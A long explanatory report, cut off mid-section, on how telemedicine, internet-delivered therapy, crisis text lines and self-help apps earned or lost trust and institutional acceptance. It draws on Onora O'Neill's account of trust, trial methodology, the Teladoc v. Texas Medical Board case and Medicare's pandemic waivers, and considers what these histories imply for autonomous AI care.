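# How telemedicine, internet therapy, crisis text lines and self-help apps earned or lost trust, and what their histories predict for autonomous AI care

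## What does it mean for a new form of care to earn trust?

A care modality is a way of delivering care, as distinct from the treatment itself. A patient can receive the same course of psychotherapy in a consulting room, over a video link or through a program on a phone. Doctors, insurers or patients have usually been suspicious of new modalities at first, and how much trust those modalities later earned has varied widely. The latest is autonomous AI care, in which an AI system makes or carries out a clinical decision, such as a diagnosis or the renewal of a prescription, without a clinician approving that case first. Telemedicine, internet therapy, crisis text lines and self-help apps have histories long enough to compare with it.

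- Telemedicine is care by a clinician at a distance, and psychiatrists in Nebraska were practising it over two-way television by 1959. Video visits became a routine part of American medicine only after March 2020.
- Internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy (ICBT) is a structured online course of treatment that researchers began to test in the late 1990s. A public clinic in Stockholm has offered it as ordinary care since 2007.
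- Crisis text lines connect people in distress with trained volunteers by text message, and Crisis Text Line, the best-known American service, opened in 2013. A dispute over its sharing of data with a company broke out in January 2022.
- Self-help apps for mental health spread after Apple opened its App Store in 2008. Woebot, a chatbot that taught cognitive behavioural techniques, opened in 2017 and closed in 2025.

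### Trust, trustworthiness, use and acceptance

In medicine, trust is a willingness to rely on a form of care that patients cannot fully check themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains that trust is an attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the person trusted. The two often do not match; for example, a patient can trust a careless surgeon or distrust a good one.

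The British philosopher Onora O'Neill built an account of public life on this distinction. Her paper *What makes a Good Auditor?* argues that trust is valuable to those who give it only when it is well placed, that is, given to the trustworthy. Investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much trust, and parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had too little. More trust is therefore a poor goal in itself. *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* proposes judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. The specific matter is essential because people trust others to do particular things. Someone might sensibly trust a text line volunteer to listen, but not trust the same volunteer to adjust a dose of lithium.

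The number of people who use a service is weak evidence that they trust it or that it is trustworthy. O'Neill (2002) argued in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that actions are better evidence of trust than answers to pollsters, but only where people have a choice. People who mistrust tap water can buy bottled water. Where opting out is hard or impossible, behaviour is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. Many patients who saw a doctor by video in the spring of 2020 could get no other appointment, and a person who downloads a free app while waiting months for a therapist has little more choice. Popularity does not establish trustworthiness either. O'Neill rejected the advertiser's claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong.

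Acceptance, by contrast, means institutional standing: clinical guidelines include the form of care, insurers or public health systems pay for it, professional rules cover it, liability is settled, and clinicians routinely refer patients to it. A form of care can have millions of users without meeting any of these conditions.

Many philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance because trust can be betrayed, while a broken alarm clock can only disappoint. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones, who concluded that one can trust only things that have wills. On that view, a patient relies on an app and trusts, if anyone, the company that built it or the doctor who suggested it. The broader definition of trust covers both attitudes, but Jones's view is useful because it draws attention to the people behind the software and whether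 anyone can hold them accountable. Accountability requires an identifiable party who must answer for harm and can be punished or made to pay compensation.

O'Neill thought that accountability, when it works, gives people a reason to behave well and gives outsiders evidence they can use without being experts. The evidence can be simple. O'Neill trusted a shop that took back socks without asking questions, because the shop had made itself vulnerable to its customers. A company that accepts liability for its product's mistakes does something similar. But O'Neill did not favor oversight for its own sake, and repeated a midwife's complaint that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. Such paperwork can take time from patients without helping the public judge the service.

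### Who grants trust, and on what grounds

Patients tend to judge a service by what it is like to use. Hlynsson, Vernmark and colleagues (2026), in *Patient experience and psychologists' attitudes toward AI in psychological treatment*, analysed interviews with 11 Swedish patients who had used an AI assistant in a trial for social anxiety. The patients valued being able to reach it in the evening and without anyone knowing. The researchers also analysed written answers from 808 psychologists and psychology students about an imagined "digital twin" that would talk to their clients between sessions. These respondents worried about responsibility and about the risk that constant availability would create dependency. One objected to having to answer for advice the twin had given. The two groups were judging different applications, so Hlynsson and colleagues did not treat the contrast as a disagreement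 about one treatment, but it does show how different patients' and professionals' grounds for judging AI care can be.

Clinicians also have assumptions about what good care requires, and trial results alone may not change them. Parri, Lau and Addy (2026), in *Therapist Skepticism and Adaptation to Teletherapy Under Enforced Uptake*, interviewed six British clinical psychologists who had never given therapy by video before the pandemic forced them to. The psychologists had expected to lose closeness with clients and to be helpless if someone became overwhelmed during a session. With practice they found workarounds, such as taking an emergency contact number in case a client vanished mid-session, and came to see video as workable, though not the same as meeting in person. These were six volunteers from one Facebook group describing past experiences, so they may not be representative of the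 profession, but their early doubts are a plausible reason why therapists were slow to adopt video therapy despite favourable evidence.

Payers, meaning insurers and public health services, decide whether a benefit is worth its price across everyone who might claim it. Regulators judge whether a product does what its maker claims at a tolerable risk. Courts usually get involved after a patient has been harmed, and decide whether anyone owed that patient a duty and failed to meet it. O'Neill observed that professionals answer to regulators, government departments, funders and legal standards at once, and that their demands can conflict. An insurer may decline to pay for software that a regulator has cleared, and patients may like a service that no doctor would refer them to.

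*Who Wants to Have an AI Therapist?* (Békés and Aafjes‐van Doorn, 2026) surveyed 658 clinicians, 451 therapy patients and 520 members of the American public, who rated three ways of getting psychological help on a five-point scale, with 3 as neutral. Video therapy with a human scored 3.81, an AI chatbot 2.92 and an AI avatar with a face and voice 2.81. Video was most popular with patients and least popular with clinicians. The groups gave chatbots similar overall ratings (2.86 from clinicians, 2.89 from patients and 2.98 from the public), although clinicians rated them lower for ease of use and convenience. Respondents' general attitudes to AI predicted these ratings better than whether they were clinicians or patients. The survey measured attitudes towards types of care, which O'Neill would distinguish from a judgement about a particular service.

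### Five signs of acceptance

Institutions leave a clearer record than attitudes do. Five signs are open to anyone who looks for them:

1. Guideline recommendation: a body that writes clinical guidelines, such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, lists the modality as an option for a stated condition.
2. Regular payment: insurers or a public health service pay for it out of ordinary budgets and under permanent rules. A research grant or an emergency waiver does not count for much.
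3. Professional rules: licensing boards and professional associations set out who may provide it and to what standard. For generative AI this work is unfinished, and Kuang et al. (2026) described the American Psychological Association as still developing its guidance for psychologists.
4. Settled liability: lawyers and malpractice insurers can tell in advance who will answer if a patient comes to harm.
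5. Routine referral: ordinary clinicians, and not only enthusiasts, send patients to it and follow up what happens there.

A regulator's permission to sell a product is not on the list, because it obliges nobody to recommend the product or pay for it.

The signs of trust may appear at different times. A health service can pay for a form of care for years before a court hears a case about it. The signs also don't prove that the care is good, since institutions can misplace their trust just as individuals do, and doctors have given up many treatments that were once standard.

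### Changing the medium and changing the agent

Parri and colleagues distinguished forms of digital care by what each one changes, though people often group video therapy and AI chatbots together as "digital health" because both reach the patient through a screen. Video therapy changes the communication channel but keeps the human therapist. A structured online program reorganises how the patient works through the tasks of therapy. An AI system may take over some or all of the therapist's role.

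A change of medium means the same human clinician gives care through a new channel. A change of agent means something other than a licensed clinician gives the care or makes the clinical decision. Some forms of care involve both changes.

| Form of care | Channel | Who helps | Who makes clinical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video visit | Video link | Licensed clinician | The same clinician |
| Guided ICBT | Website and written messages | Program, with a therapist in regular contact | The therapist |
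| Crisis text line | Text messages | Trained volunteer | The volunteer, with staff supervision |
| Unguided app | Phone | Nobody; the user works alone | Nobody; the user decides what to do |
| Autonomous AI care | Varies | AI system | AI system |

Text lines staffed by volunteers change who provides care, but only to a limited extent. The volunteer has no clinical licence but is still a person, who has a supervisor and can be kind or negligent. An unguided app removes the human helper, but it usually offers exercises and does not diagnose or prescribe. In autonomous AI care, a system makes the decisions that a clinician would otherwise make.

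Parri and colleagues feared that clinicians who had come to accept video therapy would apply the same lesson to AI without noticing that something more basic had changed, though they had no evidence that this has happened. Békés and Aafjes‐van Doorn were more hopeful, and suggested that ratings of AI might rise as people got used to it, as ratings of video therapy had. But video therapy started from a higher rating. Early in the pandemic, therapists rated it 3.42 and patients 3.49, both on the favourable side of neutral, while ratings of chatbots are now slightly unfavourable. The questionnaires were not identical, so the comparison is loose. Also, a therapist who learns that a relationship with a client can survive a video link has learned nothing about treatment without a therapist.

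### How trials measure a new form of care

Guideline writers and many payers want randomised trials, in which researchers assign participants by chance to the new treatment or to a control group for comparison. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, apart from chance differences, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the treatment. The meaning of that difference depends on what the control group received.

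A waiting-list control group gets the treatment only after the trial ends. People often enrol when they feel at their worst and would have improved somewhat anyway. Comparison with a waiting list accounts for that improvement, but *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* points out that it does not account for placebo effects. A usual-care control group gets whatever patients ordinarily get, which may be a family doctor's attention, medication or very little. An active control group gets something that resembles the treatment in time and attention but lacks its supposed working ingredient. For an app, that might be a second app with general health information.

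Active controls are the hardest test of a treatment. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants*, a meta-analysis of digital treatment trials, describes earlier work in which psychological treatments for depression showed their smallest advantage over active controls and their largest over waiting lists or usual care. It also cites an estimate, from studies of supportive talking therapy, that nearly a third of the improvement was spontaneous recovery and nearly half came from factors common to any therapy, which leaves roughly a sixth for the specific technique.

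When only the medium changes, researchers usually compare it with the same treatment in person, often in a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that the new medium is not meaningfully worse. They fix in advance the largest loss they would tolerate, called the margin. Suppose the margin is 2 points on a depression scale, and video patients finish 0.5 points worse than patients treated in person, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.7 points better to 1.7 points worse. The whole interval lies inside the margin, so video is non-inferior. If the interval had stretched to 2.4 points worse, the result would have been inconclusive. Finding "no significant difference" is not enough to show non-inferiority, because a very small trial will seldom detect a difference even when one exists. The choice of margin is also a judgement, and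 if it is too generous, a meaningfully worse treatment can pass.

Trials use different scales, so reviewers convert their results to a common unit, the effect size. This is the difference between the average outcomes of the treated and control groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If treated patients finish at 10 points on a depression scale and controls at 12, and the standard deviation is 5, the effect size is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated patient would be doing better than about 66% of the control group. In a more varied sample, with a standard deviation of 8, the same 2-point difference would give an effect size of only 0.25.

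The choice of control group can change this figure a lot. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) pooled 333 trials with 41,480 participants and compared trials that used waiting lists as controls with trials that used usual care.

| Effect size | Waiting-list trials | Usual-care trials |
|---|---|---|
| Treated group against control group | 0.95 | 0.63 |
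| Improvement within the control group | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Improvement within the treated group | 1.52 | 1.44 |

Treated patients improved by about the same amount whether trials compared them with people on waiting lists or people in usual care. Most of the gap in measured benefit came from the control groups, because people on waiting lists improved little more than half as much as people in usual care. Cuijpers and colleagues think that people who expect treatment soon may put off trying to change until it begins, while people in usual care work on their problems. Usual care may also include some effective treatment.

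Only 36% of the trials had a low risk of bias, and results varied widely between trials. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish favourable results reduced the overall effect size from 0.77 to 0.43. Trials with waiting-list controls still showed larger effects after that correction, but the difference in how much the control groups improved was no longer statistically significant. The evidence for the larger effects is therefore stronger than the evidence that control-group improvement explains them.

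In this collection, waiting-list trials tested guided self-help (which includes guided ICBT) more often than usual-care trials did. An online course with an effect size of 0.95 against a waiting list may help patients no more than a clinic treatment with an effect size of 0.63 against usual care.

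## How did telemedicine go from experiment to routine care?

### Television clinics in Nebraska and Boston

American telemedicine began with psychiatry, which depends more on conversation than on touch. Cecil Wittson, who headed the Nebraska Psychiatric Institute in Omaha, had served as a Navy psychiatrist in the Pacific and believed that telecommunications could bring mental health care to remote places. *When Television Was a Medical Device* (Humanities, 2017), by the historian and physician Jeremy Greene, describes how Wittson had the institute's new building wired for closed-circuit television and hired Reba Benschoter, who had written a master's thesis on television in education. By 1959 they and a technician had linked the institute to the anatomy department across the street with two cameras, two microphones and two television sets. A neurologist did a full examination over the link,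 and a psychiatrist led group therapy.

A grant from the National Institutes of Health then paid for a microwave link to the state mental hospital in Norfolk, 112 miles away. The hospital had three psychiatrists for 27 wards and no neurologist. After the link opened in 1964, psychiatrists in Omaha held regular therapy rounds on each ward, a neurologist could watch examinations from a distance, and relatives could talk to patients from a viewing station in Omaha. The number of inpatients fell from more than 900 in 1965 to 476 at the end of 1968, and the Nebraska team attributed part of the drop to television. The evidence for this is weak, because state hospitals across the country were discharging patients in those years as new drugs came into use, and the team had no similar hospital without television for comparison.

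Kenneth Bird, a physician at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, became interested in television through emergency medicine. In 1960 an airliner crashed on take-off from Logan Airport, and some survivors died because sightseers' cars blocked the ambulances. In 1963 the hospital and the port authority opened a medical station at the airport, with Bird in charge. Nurses staffed it day and night and telephoned a doctor when none was there. Bird recalled that an elderly woman with an injured hip had to go to the hospital by ambulance because a doctor could not diagnose her from a nurse's description over the telephone.

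Bird was also tired of sitting in traffic between the hospital and the airport. Jay Sanders, then a trainee in the emergency department, told the magazine Proto (2018) that he called Bird's idea of examining patients by television the stupidest he had ever heard. The clinic opened in April 1968 with a three-year federal grant. A nurse at the airport guided the patient through the examination while a doctor watched from the hospital, and special cameras transmitted X-rays, heart tracings and blood smears. Bird coined the word "telemedicine" in a grant proposal in 1970.

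*How Traffic and Tragedy Combined to Launch Telemedicine at Massachusetts General Hospital* (Glyman, 2023) reports that Bird's group checked the results by having a physician at the airport also examine the first 200 patients in person. In 96% of cases, the physician said the findings would be similar. The study addressed the main clinical doubt about the method, although the on-site physicians judged the agreement themselves, and airport workers and passengers were probably healthier than the hospital's usual patients.

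Some doctors changed their minds about the system after using it. Thomas Dwyer, a psychiatrist at the hospital, expected television to weaken personal contact and waste much of a psychiatrist's skill. *The use of videoconferencing with patients with psychosis*, a literature review, quotes him as "delightfully surprised" to be wrong. British psychologists interviewed by Parri and colleagues half a century later were similarly surprised. About 30 psychiatrists used the link, and Dwyer reported that all of them responded well. Some patients with schizophrenia seemed to find television easier than sharing a room with a doctor, and none of the patients with delusions incorporated the television into their delusions. These were Dwyer's own impressions of a service he ran and was enthusiastic about, and he had no control group.

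Other people remained doubtful. Bird's papers include a parody of a Rolling Stones song, typed on the clinic's letterhead, in which the singer doesn't want a doctor peering down his throat from miles away. "The Doctor Who Wasn't There" (2023), a review in the *Journal of Medical Regulation* of Greene's later book of the same name, describes a practical problem familiar from modern video calls. Doctors had to look into the camera to avoid seeming to look away, but then they could hardly see the patient. One early service mounted its large television above everyone's heads, and the staff moved it to the floor after people began to call the doctor's image "The Face of God".

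### Why the early projects ended

The federal government sponsored fourteen telemedicine demonstrations over about a decade, Greene wrote in the Boston Review in spring 2020. They served rural New England, Alaska, Puerto Rico, the jails of Miami-Dade County and poor districts of Chicago and New York. Starting in December 1972, the physician Carter Marshall used cable television to connect nurse practitioners at a public housing clinic in East Harlem to doctors at Mount Sinai Hospital. Many patients talked more freely on television than in person. Marshall suggested that children found the nurse less threatening on a screen because she could not give them an injection.

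The health economist Charlotte Muller calculated how such a service might pay for itself. If each clinic needed about 5% of a supervising physician's time, one physician could support 20 nurse practitioners in 20 clinics. But the link no longer existed when Muller published the analysis in 1977. The federal health department had withdrawn its money in 1975. A pediatrician at Mount Sinai had spent mornings at the console for more than two years without pay, which shows that the service was barely part of the hospital's ordinary work. An official said the project had proved its point and had "gone about as far as it can go".

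By the early 1980s all the federally funded projects had closed. Greene considers them technical successes and attributes their closure to the Reagan administration's budget cuts. The Institute of Medicine's *Telemedicine* (1996) put more of the blame on the projects themselves, because telecommunications were expensive, the equipment was awkward, and few organisers had a business plan or knew what results they would need to continue. Both explanations can be true, since the projects depended on grants and needed someone else willing to pay when the grants ended. Neither Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled Americans, nor private insurers had taken on the cost.

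Greene sees a recurring pattern in these disappointments. In a Greenwall Foundation interview, *Can We Fix Failed Hype Cycles in Telehealth?* (2023), he said that promoters of each new medium promise less work and fairer access, critics fear that it will dehumanise medicine, and the outcome usually matches neither prediction. Doctors had both embraced and resented the telephone long before television, according to Hopkins Medicine's *Empty Promises?* (2023). Parents held children up to the receiver so the doctor could hear a cough, while doctors complained of calls at all hours and feared malpractice suits over missed diagnoses. From the 1980s, telemedicine grew again, more through private business than through clinics for the poor.

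### The evidence that persuaded specialists

Hospitals meanwhile found narrower uses for telemedicine. Radiologists already worked from images, so reading them in another building changed little about the job. *Telemedicine in the United States* (Hyder and Razzak, 2020) cites an estimate that radiology made up more than half of all American telemedicine services in 2014.

Stroke care had a more urgent reason to use video. A drug that dissolves clots can limit the damage from many strokes, but doctors have to give it within hours, and it can cause fatal bleeding if the stroke was caused by a bleed. Few small hospitals have a specialist available to decide whether to use it. Hyder and Razzak note that in 2013 the United States had about four neurologists for every 100,000 people and more than 700,000 strokes a year. With "telestroke", a neurologist elsewhere examines the patient by video and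 advises the emergency doctor.

The STRokE DOC trial, which Meyer, Raman and colleagues published in 2008, tested whether video consultations were better than telephone ones. Four hospitals in California consulted a distant stroke specialist about 222 patients. The researchers randomly assigned half of the patients to video, which also allowed the specialist to see the brain scan, and half to telephone. Experts who later reviewed each case judged that the decision to give or withhold the drug had been correct for 98% of the video patients and 82% of the telephone patients.

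The trial showed that specialists could make good decisions by video, which had been the point most in doubt. It did not show that patients recovered better. Disability and deaths after 90 days did not differ significantly between the groups, but the video patients had started with more severe strokes, which complicates the comparison. With 111 patients in each group, the trial was also too small to detect modest differences in survival. In 2009, more than a decade before the pandemic, the American Heart Association and the American Stroke Association recommended video consultation for hospitals without a stroke specialist on site.

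Two randomized trials compared seeing a psychiatrist by video with seeing one in person. Ruskin and colleagues (2004) studied 119 depressed American veterans over eight sessions in six months. Both groups improved, with no significant difference between them, but the trial was too small to establish equivalence. O'Reilly, Bishop and colleagues (2007) therefore designed a larger trial in Ontario to test for equivalence, with 495 patients referred by family doctors and up to four months of follow-up. Outcomes were equivalent, patients were similarly satisfied, and video cost at least 10% less per patient.

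The Ontario psychiatrists gave the same consultations in both groups, so the trial tested only the change of medium. Early telepsychiatry also kept much of the ordinary setting. *Telepsychiatry*, a guide for clinicians, describes patients who still travelled to a clinic, sat in a waiting room and had a staff member beside them during the video session. Evidence from such services did not necessarily apply to a patient alone at home.

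Some commercial services did much worse. Hyder and Razzak describe a 2016 study by Resneck and colleagues, in which researchers posed as patients and sent photographs of skin conditions to telemedicine websites and apps. None asked for identification, and some assigned cases to foreign doctors who weren't licensed in the patient's state. The doctors did well when a picture was enough for the diagnosis, but missed major conditions, including secondary syphilis, when the diagnosis depended on asking about the patient's history. So by the late 2010s, good evidence supported particular uses of telemedicine by particular specialists, but some companies selling it warranted caution.

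### Licences, location rules and the in-person examination

Legal obstacles remained even after favourable trials. American states license doctors separately, and a doctor generally needs a licence in the state where the patient is. A psychiatrist in Omaha, Nebraska, who treats someone in Iowa needs an Iowa licence. In 2014 the Federation of State Medical Boards introduced a compact that lets doctors apply for further licences through their home state. This saves repeated checks, but doctors still need a separate licence for each state and pay a fee for each one.

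Medicare's location rules were a bigger obstacle to regular payment. KFF's *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026) explains that Medicare generally paid for telehealth only if the patient lived in a rural area and travelled to an approved site, such as a clinic, to use the video link. Medicare also excluded telephone calls and many kinds of provider. The location rules still applied in July 2019, with exceptions for stroke, end-stage kidney disease and substance use disorders. Medicare's decisions also affected other insurers. In a 2014 survey that Hyder and Razzak cite, hospitals reported that they did not bill for telemedicine because neither government programs nor major private insurers would pay.

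Many states also had rules that could require a doctor to examine a new patient in person before prescribing. Supporters wanted to stop careless prescribing over the internet, but the rules also prevented companies from offering telephone or video consultations to new patients. The longest fight over such a rule took place in Texas.

### Teladoc v. Texas Medical Board

Teladoc, a Dallas company, sold employers access to doctors by telephone. When an employee requested a consultation, a doctor read the employee's records, called back, and could prescribe some medicines. The doctors held Texas licences and, according to the company, did not prescribe controlled drugs such as narcotics.

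A 2003 Texas rule required doctors, before prescribing, to make a diagnosis through acceptable practices "such as" a history, a physical examination and appropriate tests. In June 2011 the Texas Medical Board, which licenses and disciplines doctors, wrote to Teladoc that the rule required a face-to-face examination. Teladoc sued in state court, which blocked the new interpretation in July. In December 2014 an appeals court sided with Teladoc, holding that the board had in effect replaced "such as" with "including" and could not amend a rule by letter.

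The board then tried to change the rule itself, issuing an emergency version in January 2015 that required a face-to-face visit before any prescription. A state court blocked that too. On April 10 the board adopted a permanent version through the normal procedure, to take effect on June 3. Teladoc and two of its doctors sued in federal court on April 29, this time under antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade. Most of the board's members were practising doctors, so Teladoc argued that the rule was an agreement among competitors to keep out a cheaper rival.

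The board based its case on safety. Doctors gave sworn statements that some complaints need a physical examination. One described a patient with ear pain who got antibiotic drops from a Teladoc doctor, but a later examination showed a sinus infection. The board also argued that patients do better with a regular doctor who keeps a continuous record. Only about a third of Teladoc's patients agreed to have their record sent to their own doctor.

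Teladoc based its case on price and access. A consultation typically cost $40, compared with an average of $145 for a doctor's visit and $1,957 for an emergency room visit. About half of its patients had no regular doctor, and parts of rural Texas had few doctors.

On May 29, Judge Robert Pitman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas blocked the rule while the case, *Teladoc, Inc. v. Texas Medical Board* (2015), continued. He treated the board's stories of misdiagnosis as anecdotes. Teladoc had countered with its own, including one about a patient whom a Teladoc doctor sent to hospital in the early stages of a heart attack. The judge also noted that Texas already held Teladoc's doctors to the same standard of care as other doctors, and that the board could discipline them if they fell short.

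The board had also relied on a Californian study of Teladoc, but Ateev Mehrotra, one of the study's two researchers, told the court that the board had presented hypotheses from the introduction as findings. In the data, 6% of Teladoc calls for the three most common conditions led to follow-up care, compared with 13% of office visits and 20% of emergency room visits. These figures undermined the board's claim that telephone care led to more follow-up. They did not prove that telephone diagnosis was as accurate as in-person diagnosis, since patients with milder complaints may be more likely to telephone, and a patient with a missed diagnosis does not always come back.

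The ruling was also narrower than it might appear, because the Texas board chose not to claim immunity from antitrust law at that stage, though state agencies usually can. In February 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by active members of the profession has immunity only if the state actively supervises its decisions. *Teladoc Antitrust Litigation Reaches the End of the Road* (Semko, 2017) describes that case, in which North Carolina's dental board had tried to stop people who were not dentists from whitening teeth. When the Texas board did claim immunity, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas rejected the claim in a second order in December 2015, because neither the state's courts nor its legislature could review the substance of the board's rules and modify them.

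The board appealed, and the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department supported Teladoc. The board later dropped the appeal, and the two sides put the case on hold to negotiate. The Texas legislature settled the matter in May 2017 with Senate Bill 1107. Hooper Lundy's *Texas Telemedicine Update* (2017) sets out the new terms. A doctor could take on a new patient without first meeting in person, either by live video or by telephone with relevant images or medical records. Telemedicine had to meet the same standard of care as an in-person visit, and agencies could not set a higher one. Doctors had to give patients instructions for follow-up care and could not prescribe controlled drugs for chronic pain by telemedicine. The board's revised rules took effect on November 26, and Teladoc withdrew its suit three days later.

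No court held a full trial on whether telephone consultations were safe. The board's position weakened because it had little systematic evidence of harm and a visible interest in the result. The legislature could accept remote visits without creating a new system of accountability because the prescriber, unlike the AI system that renews prescriptions in a recent Utah pilot, was still a licensed doctor whom the board could discipline and a patient could sue. Texas insurers could not refuse to pay for a covered service just because a doctor provided it remotely, but they could pay less for it and did not have to cover consultations by telephone alone.

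### The waivers of March 2020

When the pandemic began, federal and state governments removed most of the remaining barriers within weeks. In March 2020 the federal health secretary waived Medicare's location rules, so patients in cities and at home qualified for coverage. Medicare expanded the list of services it covered, paid for many telephone consultations, and let doctors take on new patients remotely. It paid the same for video visits as for in-person ones. All fifty states relaxed some licensing requirements, and federal officials said they would not penalise clinicians for using ordinary video software such as FaceTime or Zoom.

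Telehealth use rose suddenly and then settled well below its peak. KFF measured the share of people in traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, who used telehealth at least once in a quarter. *Telehealth and Outpatient Utilization*, a preprint covering 2019 to 2024, measured telehealth's share of ordinary consultations.

| Measure | Before | Peak | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using telehealth in the quarter | 6.9% (January to March 2020) | 46.7% (April to June 2020) | 12.5% (April to June 2025) |
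| Share of ordinary consultations | 0.1% (before the pandemic) | 41.0% (April 2020) | 5.7–7.0% (2023–2024) |

KFF's estimate that telehealth use in 2025 was nearly twice the pre-pandemic level understates the growth, because its baseline quarter includes the last weeks of March 2020, when clinics were already closing. Only about 0.25% of people in Medicare used telehealth at any time in 2016.

The peak is weak evidence of trust because patients had little choice that spring. The later figures are better evidence, since by then patients could go back to the clinic, and most did. Continued use of telehealth varied widely by specialty, from 43.8% of consultations in the specialties that used it most to 1.2% in those that used it least. Psychiatry was among the heaviest users early in the pandemic, while surgical specialties largely returned to seeing patients in person.

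By 2025, a decade after the Texas lawsuit, telehealth had become part of ordinary doctors' work and was no longer mainly the business of specialist companies. *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown* (Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) counted 11.1 million telehealth visits in traditional Medicare in the first half of that year. Nearly 30% of the clinicians who saw Medicare patients provided at least one.

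Payers had feared that easy access would lead patients to add video visits to their usual appointments. Lee and colleagues at the University of Michigan examined Medicare claims for 538.8 million outpatient visits between January 2019 and June 2024. HealthDay's *Telehealth Has Not Driven Up Total Health Care Visits* (2026) reports that total visits stayed level or fell, even in specialties that used telehealth heavily. Lee said in the University of Michigan IHPI's *With telehealth coverage on the brink, study shows it hasn’t driven up* that concern about "runaway utilization" was paralysing the policy debate. KFF cites other research that found modest increases in visits and spending in areas with more telehealth, so telehealth may add some cost, but neither result suggests a surge.

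Greene's concern about fairness has mixed support. Early in the pandemic, while seeing patients at a community clinic in Baltimore, Greene thought telemedicine was mainly serving richer, white patients who needed help least. One patient with suspected COVID-19 had no mobile phone, so Greene monitored him by landline. In 2024, however, 35% of Medicare patients who also had Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes, used telehealth, compared with 23% of other Medicare patients. Rural patients used it less than urban ones (19% against 26%), although Medicare had originally restricted telehealth to rural areas to help them.

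### Stimulants by video

Another waiver covered controlled drugs. Since 2008, federal law has generally required clinicians to examine patients in person before prescribing these drugs over the internet. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) suspended that requirement during the pandemic. Cerebral and Done, two online mental health companies, began prescribing Adderall and other stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder to patients their clinicians had met only remotely. Both advertised heavily on social media, and in December 2022 Safdar and Fuller reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that misleading advertisements had fuelled the growth of online mental health companies.

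Prosecutors accused Done of designing its service around prescriptions. They said the company limited the length of first appointments, refilled prescriptions automatically, and paid its clinicians nothing for follow-up consultations. According to the Justice Department, Done arranged prescriptions for more than 40 million pills and took in over $100 million. In November 2025 a federal jury in California convicted Done's founder and its clinical president of conspiring to distribute controlled drugs and to commit health care fraud.

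Cerebral avoided a criminal trial by agreeing with federal prosecutors in New York in November 2024 to pay more than $3.6 million over business practices that had encouraged improper prescribing of stimulants. Earlier that year, it had agreed to pay more than $7 million after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of passing patients' sensitive data to advertisers and making subscriptions hard to cancel.

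The damage to trust showed in other institutions' decisions. In May 2022 the pharmacy chains CVS and Walmart said they would stop filling the two companies' prescriptions for controlled drugs. When the DEA proposed permanent rules for remote prescribing in 2023, it excluded the class of drugs that includes Adderall, so new patients would again have needed an in-person examination to get them. Thousands of patients and clinicians objected. The agency extended the waiver instead, and by late 2024 it had done so three times.

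These cases give some support to the Texas board's fear that a doctor who has never met a patient will prescribe carelessly, but the companies also gave their licensed clinicians reasons to prescribe quickly and see patients less. Abuse on this scale appears to have been rare. KFF reports that federal investigators found billing patterns that posed a high risk to Medicare among only 0.2% of the providers who billed for telehealth in the first year of the pandemic.

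### What happened when Medicare stopped paying

Congress never made most of the Medicare waivers permanent. It extended them to the end of 2024, then to March 2025, then to September 30, 2025. Congress had not passed another extension when the government shut down on October 1, so the old location rules came back. The main exception was mental health care, because a December 2020 law had permanently removed the location rules for it. A bulletin from Medicare's administrators, quoted in AAPP's *Telehealth During the Federal Shutdown* (2025), confirmed that the restrictions applied only to services "that are not behavioral and mental health services".

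The lapse was a natural experiment because payment became uncertain overnight while patients, doctors and software stayed much the same. Mehrotra and colleagues used records from health systems across the country to compare the first 17 days of October with the previous three months. Telemedicine's share of visits fell by 24% among patients in traditional Medicare. This is a relative fall, so a share of 5% would have dropped to 3.8%. In several states, including Florida and New York, the decline across all Medicare patients was close to 40% or more.

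Many older Americans choose private Medicare Advantage plans instead of traditional Medicare. These plans could keep covering telehealth under their own rules, yet telehealth's share of visits fell by 13% among their members too, compared with 24% in traditional Medicare. If nothing else affected the two groups differently, the 11-point difference is a rough estimate of the effect of losing coverage. The full effect may have been larger, because clinicians who were unsure about payment may have cancelled video appointments for everyone, and the 24% is an average that includes mental health visits, which Medicare still covered. But the researchers had no earlier October for comparison, so some of the decline could be seasonal.

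After five years of routine use, Medicare telemedicine still depended on a vote in Congress. Mehrotra and colleagues think clinicians cut back during the shutdown because they did not know whether Medicare would pay them once the government reopened. Most telemedicine visits continued, perhaps because clinicians expected Congress to make up the payments, as it did. But some patients went without care in the meantime, as PBS reported in *Medicare patients go without needed treatment as government shutdown disrupts telehealth* (2025).

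The shutdown ended on November 12. The law that ended it restored coverage retroactively, but only until January 30, 2026 (National Law Review, *Congress Creates Yet Another Cliff for Medicare Telehealth Extensions*, 2025). A later law extended most of the waivers to December 31, 2027. Mental health care can continue by video or telephone after that date, but patients starting remote treatment will need to have had an in-person visit in the previous six months unless Congress delays that requirement again. A bill to make the broader coverage permanent has supporters in both parties, but as of March 2026 Congress had not scheduled a vote on it.

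## How did internet-delivered therapy become standard treatment in some countries?

Sweden made internet-delivered therapy a permanent part of public psychiatry in 2007, when Medicare still did not cover most video visits. The therapy was also a bigger change from ordinary practice than telemedicine was. A psychiatrist does much the same work by video as in person, but in guided internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy (ICBT), patients learn mostly from a program, while a therapist reads their exercises and writes back.

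### How a guided course works

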